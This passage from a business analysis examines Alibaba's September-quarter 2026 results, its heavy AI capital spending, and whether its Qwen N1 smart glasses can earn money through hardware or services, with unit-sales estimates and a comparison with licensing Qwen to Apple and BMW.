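Alibaba reorganised its accounts along similar lines in the June quarter. It now reports the cloud and T-Head together as AI Cloud and Compute Services. A separate division, AI Labs and Applications, holds the model laboratory, the Qwen consumer business and QwenWork, an AI product for offices. The glasses come from the Qwen consumer business, so they presumably belong to this division.

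### Which businesses earn money

*云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), a Tencent News report, sets out the September-quarter results that Alibaba published on 19 November. Alibaba usually compares its divisions by adjusted EBITA, which is profit before interest, tax and certain other costs.

| September quarter 2026 | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change in a year | Adjusted EBITA (billion yuan) |
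|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce | 197.2 | +2% | 38.9 |
| AI Cloud and Compute Services | 61.0 | +53% | 8.8 |
| AI Labs and Applications | 4.4 | +51% | −10.5 |
| Whole group | 271.5 | +10% | 32.6 |

(The group figures also include smaller businesses, central costs and adjustments for sales between divisions.)

The cloud business is the clearest success of the AI strategy. Its revenue from outside customers rose 64%. Sales of AI-related products more than doubled from a year earlier for the 13th quarter in a row, reaching 17.9 billion yuan. The division's profit also more than doubled.

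AI Labs and Applications spent about 3.4 yuan for every yuan it earned. Its loss of 10.5 billion yuan was three times that of a year earlier, though smaller than the 13.9 billion yuan it lost in the June quarter. Alibaba blamed the loss on spending on AI capabilities and the rising cost of inference (the computing needed to answer users' requests) in the Qwen app. The loss also covers model research and the office product, and Alibaba does not publish the consumer assistant's share separately.

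Net profit for ordinary shareholders tripled to 64.5 billion yuan, mainly because Alibaba's investments rose in value. Without such items, profit was 19.9 billion yuan, up 92% from a year earlier but well below the 26.6 billion analysts expected.

Alibaba made a profit but spent more cash than its operations brought in. In the quarter ending September 30, 2026, capital spending, mostly on AI infrastructure, rose to 50.5 billion yuan from 31.5 billion a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Operations brought in 15.7 billion yuan in cash, 第一财经 reported, and the free cash outflow was 34.5 billion yuan.

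Alibaba can afford this for some time. It had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June, enough to cover nearly 14 such quarters, not counting its debts. It raised another HK$80 billion by selling shares in August.

But Wu expects spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive only in the second half of 2028. In November, Wu also said that Alibaba might reduce its long-term computing targets and total investment because of changing rules on access to computing power, including new export controls. Alibaba's capital spending in the June and September quarters was 118 billion yuan, almost a third of the 380 billion it had planned for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

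Wu expects investment in AI computing to pay for itself within three years. That is easier to believe for a data centre, which has customers waiting to rent it, than for a consumer assistant, which costs more to run as use grows.

### The argument for glasses

Bloomberg describes the glasses as an intended entry point to Alibaba's AI tools and agents, a strategy it compares to Meta's. 雷峰网 puts the business logic bluntly: the hardware is a cost and the services are the profit. Alibaba can sell glasses for little or no profit if their owners then use its assistant for everyday errands. Spelled out, the argument needs four things to be true:

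1. People will wear the glasses for much of the day.
2. Looking and speaking will be easier than using a phone for some tasks.
3. The company that supplies the assistant will influence where people buy things.
4. Alibaba's services will earn money from those purchases.

If any one of them fails, the argument largely fails too. For example, if people don't wear the glasses, the assistant can't influence what they buy, however good it is.

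### Will people wear them all day?

Many people already wear glasses all day, which is the best evidence in Alibaba's favour. They can replace their usual pair with one that takes prescription lenses, weighs about 40 grams and keeps running during a battery change. People with good eyesight would have to start wearing glasses, and contact-lens wearers would have to give up their contacts.

So far, the evidence on lasting use is poor. The chief executive of the rival maker RayNeo put long-term use of AI glasses in 2025 at below 6%. Glasses have improved since then, and shipments of camera glasses in China are growing, but shipment figures do not measure how many pairs people still wear after three months.

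Lai Jianhua, the Qwen trainer, told 雷峰网 that the early users of Qwen's new hardware included people buying translation devices before a trip abroad. These customers have a clear need, but it may last only two weeks. Someone who uses the N1 only on holiday may be satisfied with it as a translation device, but has almost no value to Alibaba as a regular food delivery customer.

Alibaba's staff seem aware that the market is immature. A member of the Qwen hardware team told Caixin that the N1 series was more about exploring new technology. The Pro costs more to make and is mainly for enthusiasts, while the standard N1 is for a wider public.

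### Is it easier than a phone?

To use a phone, people have to take it out, open an app and enter what they want. 雁秋 argues that Qwen wants the interaction to start earlier, when someone looks at a thing and asks about it. This saves effort for a traveller with a suitcase in one hand and a coffee in the other.

The advantage of glasses is much smaller for someone on a sofa, where much online shopping happens. The phone is within reach, and its screen can show twenty jackets at once, with sizes and reviews. So glasses help mainly with short tasks away from home, such as paying for parking or checking a price, and many of those tasks involve little money.

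The assistant on the phone is also improving, which gives its users less reason to buy the glasses. The Qwen app already covers more than 20 kinds of service, including shopping, travel and work, and in October Alibaba launched Qwen Go!, an agent that runs in the cloud and carries out tasks across different platforms. Alibaba still gains when people use the app, without needing to make hardware.

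### Who decides where a purchase goes?

A phone search for running shoes shows many offers, and the user picks one. A spoken answer has room for only one or two. If the assistant names a pair on Taobao and offers to order it, many people will accept, especially for cheap or familiar goods. The company that chooses which product the assistant names has more power over what people buy than a search engine that shows a full page of results.

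Alibaba also has a defensive reason to make glasses. Merchants pay it for advertising and marketing because shoppers look for goods in its apps. If shoppers start asking another company's assistant what to buy, merchants will have less reason to pay for a prominent place on Taobao. Alibaba's income from these payments, which it calls customer management revenue, fell 7% in the June quarter and 5% in the September quarter. Without the effect of a support programme for merchants, it would have risen 1% in both quarters.

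Alibaba's management said in August that 250 million people had first tried AI-assisted shopping through the agent functions of the Qwen app. This shows that people are willing to try it, but the rate of completed tasks and the effect on sales are still unproven. The figure could include someone who asked for a gift idea once and bought nothing.

Smart speakers are a discouraging precedent. 雁秋 notes that their makers also sold hardware cheaply to profit from services. Amazon sold millions of Echo speakers, but people mostly used them for music, timers and the weather, and rarely shopped by voice. Unlike speakers, glasses have a camera, so the wearer can ask about a product without naming it. However, the wearer still cannot see a product before buying it unless it is in front of them.

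Alibaba's influence over what wearers buy also depends on their trust. A wearer who finds the same shoes 100 yuan cheaper on JD.com may stop asking Qwen for prices. The assistant becomes less useful the more Alibaba uses it to favour its own shops, and dissatisfied buyers can choose glasses from Huawei or Xiaomi, which have their own assistants.

### Would Alibaba's services profit?

Few companies could handle as many of a wearer's errands as Alibaba. Its map app, Amap, had a record of about 370 million users on 1 October, the first day of the national holiday, according to 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*. Taobao and Tmall sell almost everything, Fliggy books travel, and Alipay handles payment.

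But most of these purchases would happen anyway. If a wearer orders their usual lunch through the glasses instead of the Taobao app, Alibaba gains nothing and pays for the extra computing. The glasses add sales only when the purchase would otherwise have gone to a competitor or not happened. Wearers of Huawei's glasses can already pay through Alipay, so Alibaba's partners also benefit from some rival devices.

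Some of the errands that suit glasses best, such as ordering food by voice, fall under Alibaba's fast-delivery business, which is still losing money, though less than before. The company aims to make fast retail as a whole profitable in the financial year ending in March 2029. Until then, extra voice orders may increase both revenue and losses.

### What a million pairs would bring in

Alibaba has not published a shipment target, so the unit sales below are assumptions. They are multiplied by 2,899 yuan, the lower of the two list prices reported for the N1, and the resulting revenue is compared with Alibaba's September-quarter revenue of 271.5 billion yuan and capital spending of 50.5 billion. At the 2,999 yuan that Bloomberg reported, revenue from the glasses would be about 3% higher.

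| Pairs sold in one quarter | Revenue | Share of group revenue | Relative to capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.29 billion yuan | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 611,000 (every pair of smart glasses shipped in China in the second quarter) | 1.77 billion yuan | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.90 billion yuan | 1.1% | 5.7% |

Alibaba would have to sell 17.4 million pairs to match one quarter's capital spending. That is almost five times as many smart glasses as all makers shipped worldwide in the second quarter.

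Profit would be far smaller than revenue. An N1 brings in about 2,309 yuan after the launch discount and value-added tax. If a fifth of that were left after the cost of making and selling the glasses, which is a guess, each pair would earn 462 yuan. A million pairs would earn 462 million yuan, about as much as AI Labs and Applications lost every four days in the September quarter.

Services would have to do better, and the sum depends mostly on how many people keep wearing the glasses. Assume that Alibaba keeps 5% of the value of each extra purchase as profit and that a pair lasts two years. To earn another 462 yuan per pair, it needs:

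462 ÷ 0.05 ÷ 24 = 385 yuan of extra purchases a month

That is plausible for an enthusiastic user. But if only 6% of buyers keep using the glasses, each of them would have to spend about 6,400 yuan more a month with Alibaba to make up for everyone who stopped. Few people would spend that much more because of their glasses.

Even if every owner spent the extra 385 yuan, a million pairs would add only about 58 million yuan of profit a quarter, or 0.15% of what the e-commerce division earns. Reaching 1% would take about 6.7 million active wearers. 雷峰网 quotes a forecast that 4.51 million pairs will ship in China in 2026, up 78%, which implies that all makers together shipped about 2.5 million there in 2025.

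Hardware sales therefore cannot justify the effort, and service use could do so only if the market became many times larger. Meanwhile, the glasses are a cheap way to prepare for that growth. If Alibaba lost 500 yuan on each of a million pairs, it would lose 500 million yuan in total, about 1% of one quarter's capital spending. In return, it would learn how people use an assistant that can see, and it would have a product ready if glasses start to replace some uses of the phone. This fits the hardware team's description of the N1 as an exploration better than it fits talk of a new mass-market gateway.

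### Supplying Qwen to other makers

Alibaba could also leave the hardware to others and supply the assistant, and it already does some of this. In October, 雷峰网 reported that Apple's Tim Cook had said Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's devices, would use Qwen in China, with a test version due at the end of the month. The site also reported that Qwen was coming to BMW's iX3, an electric car. Alibaba Cloud also sells access to Qwen models, which a glasses maker could build into its own assistant.

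This route reaches far more people because Apple has a huge number of customers in China who already carry its phones everywhere. Alibaba does not have to design a frame, hold stock or handle returns. It can also earn money from each request through its cloud business, which is already profitable.

The drawback of supplying Qwen to Apple is that Apple decides when its assistant calls on Qwen, what information Qwen receives and which shop opens when someone wants to buy. Qwen might answer the question about the shoes without Alibaba getting the sale. With its own glasses, Alibaba can connect the question to Taobao by default. It can also add hardware such as the eye cameras before other makers see a reason to pay for them.

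Alibaba can sell its own glasses and also offer Qwen to other makers, but each can hinder the other. A company such as Rokid may hesitate to give a direct competitor a central place in its product, and Huawei and Xiaomi want customers to use their own assistants. Alibaba will have less need for its own glasses if other makers adopt Qwen widely. If they refuse, it can still reach wearers through the N1, but only those who buy a pair.
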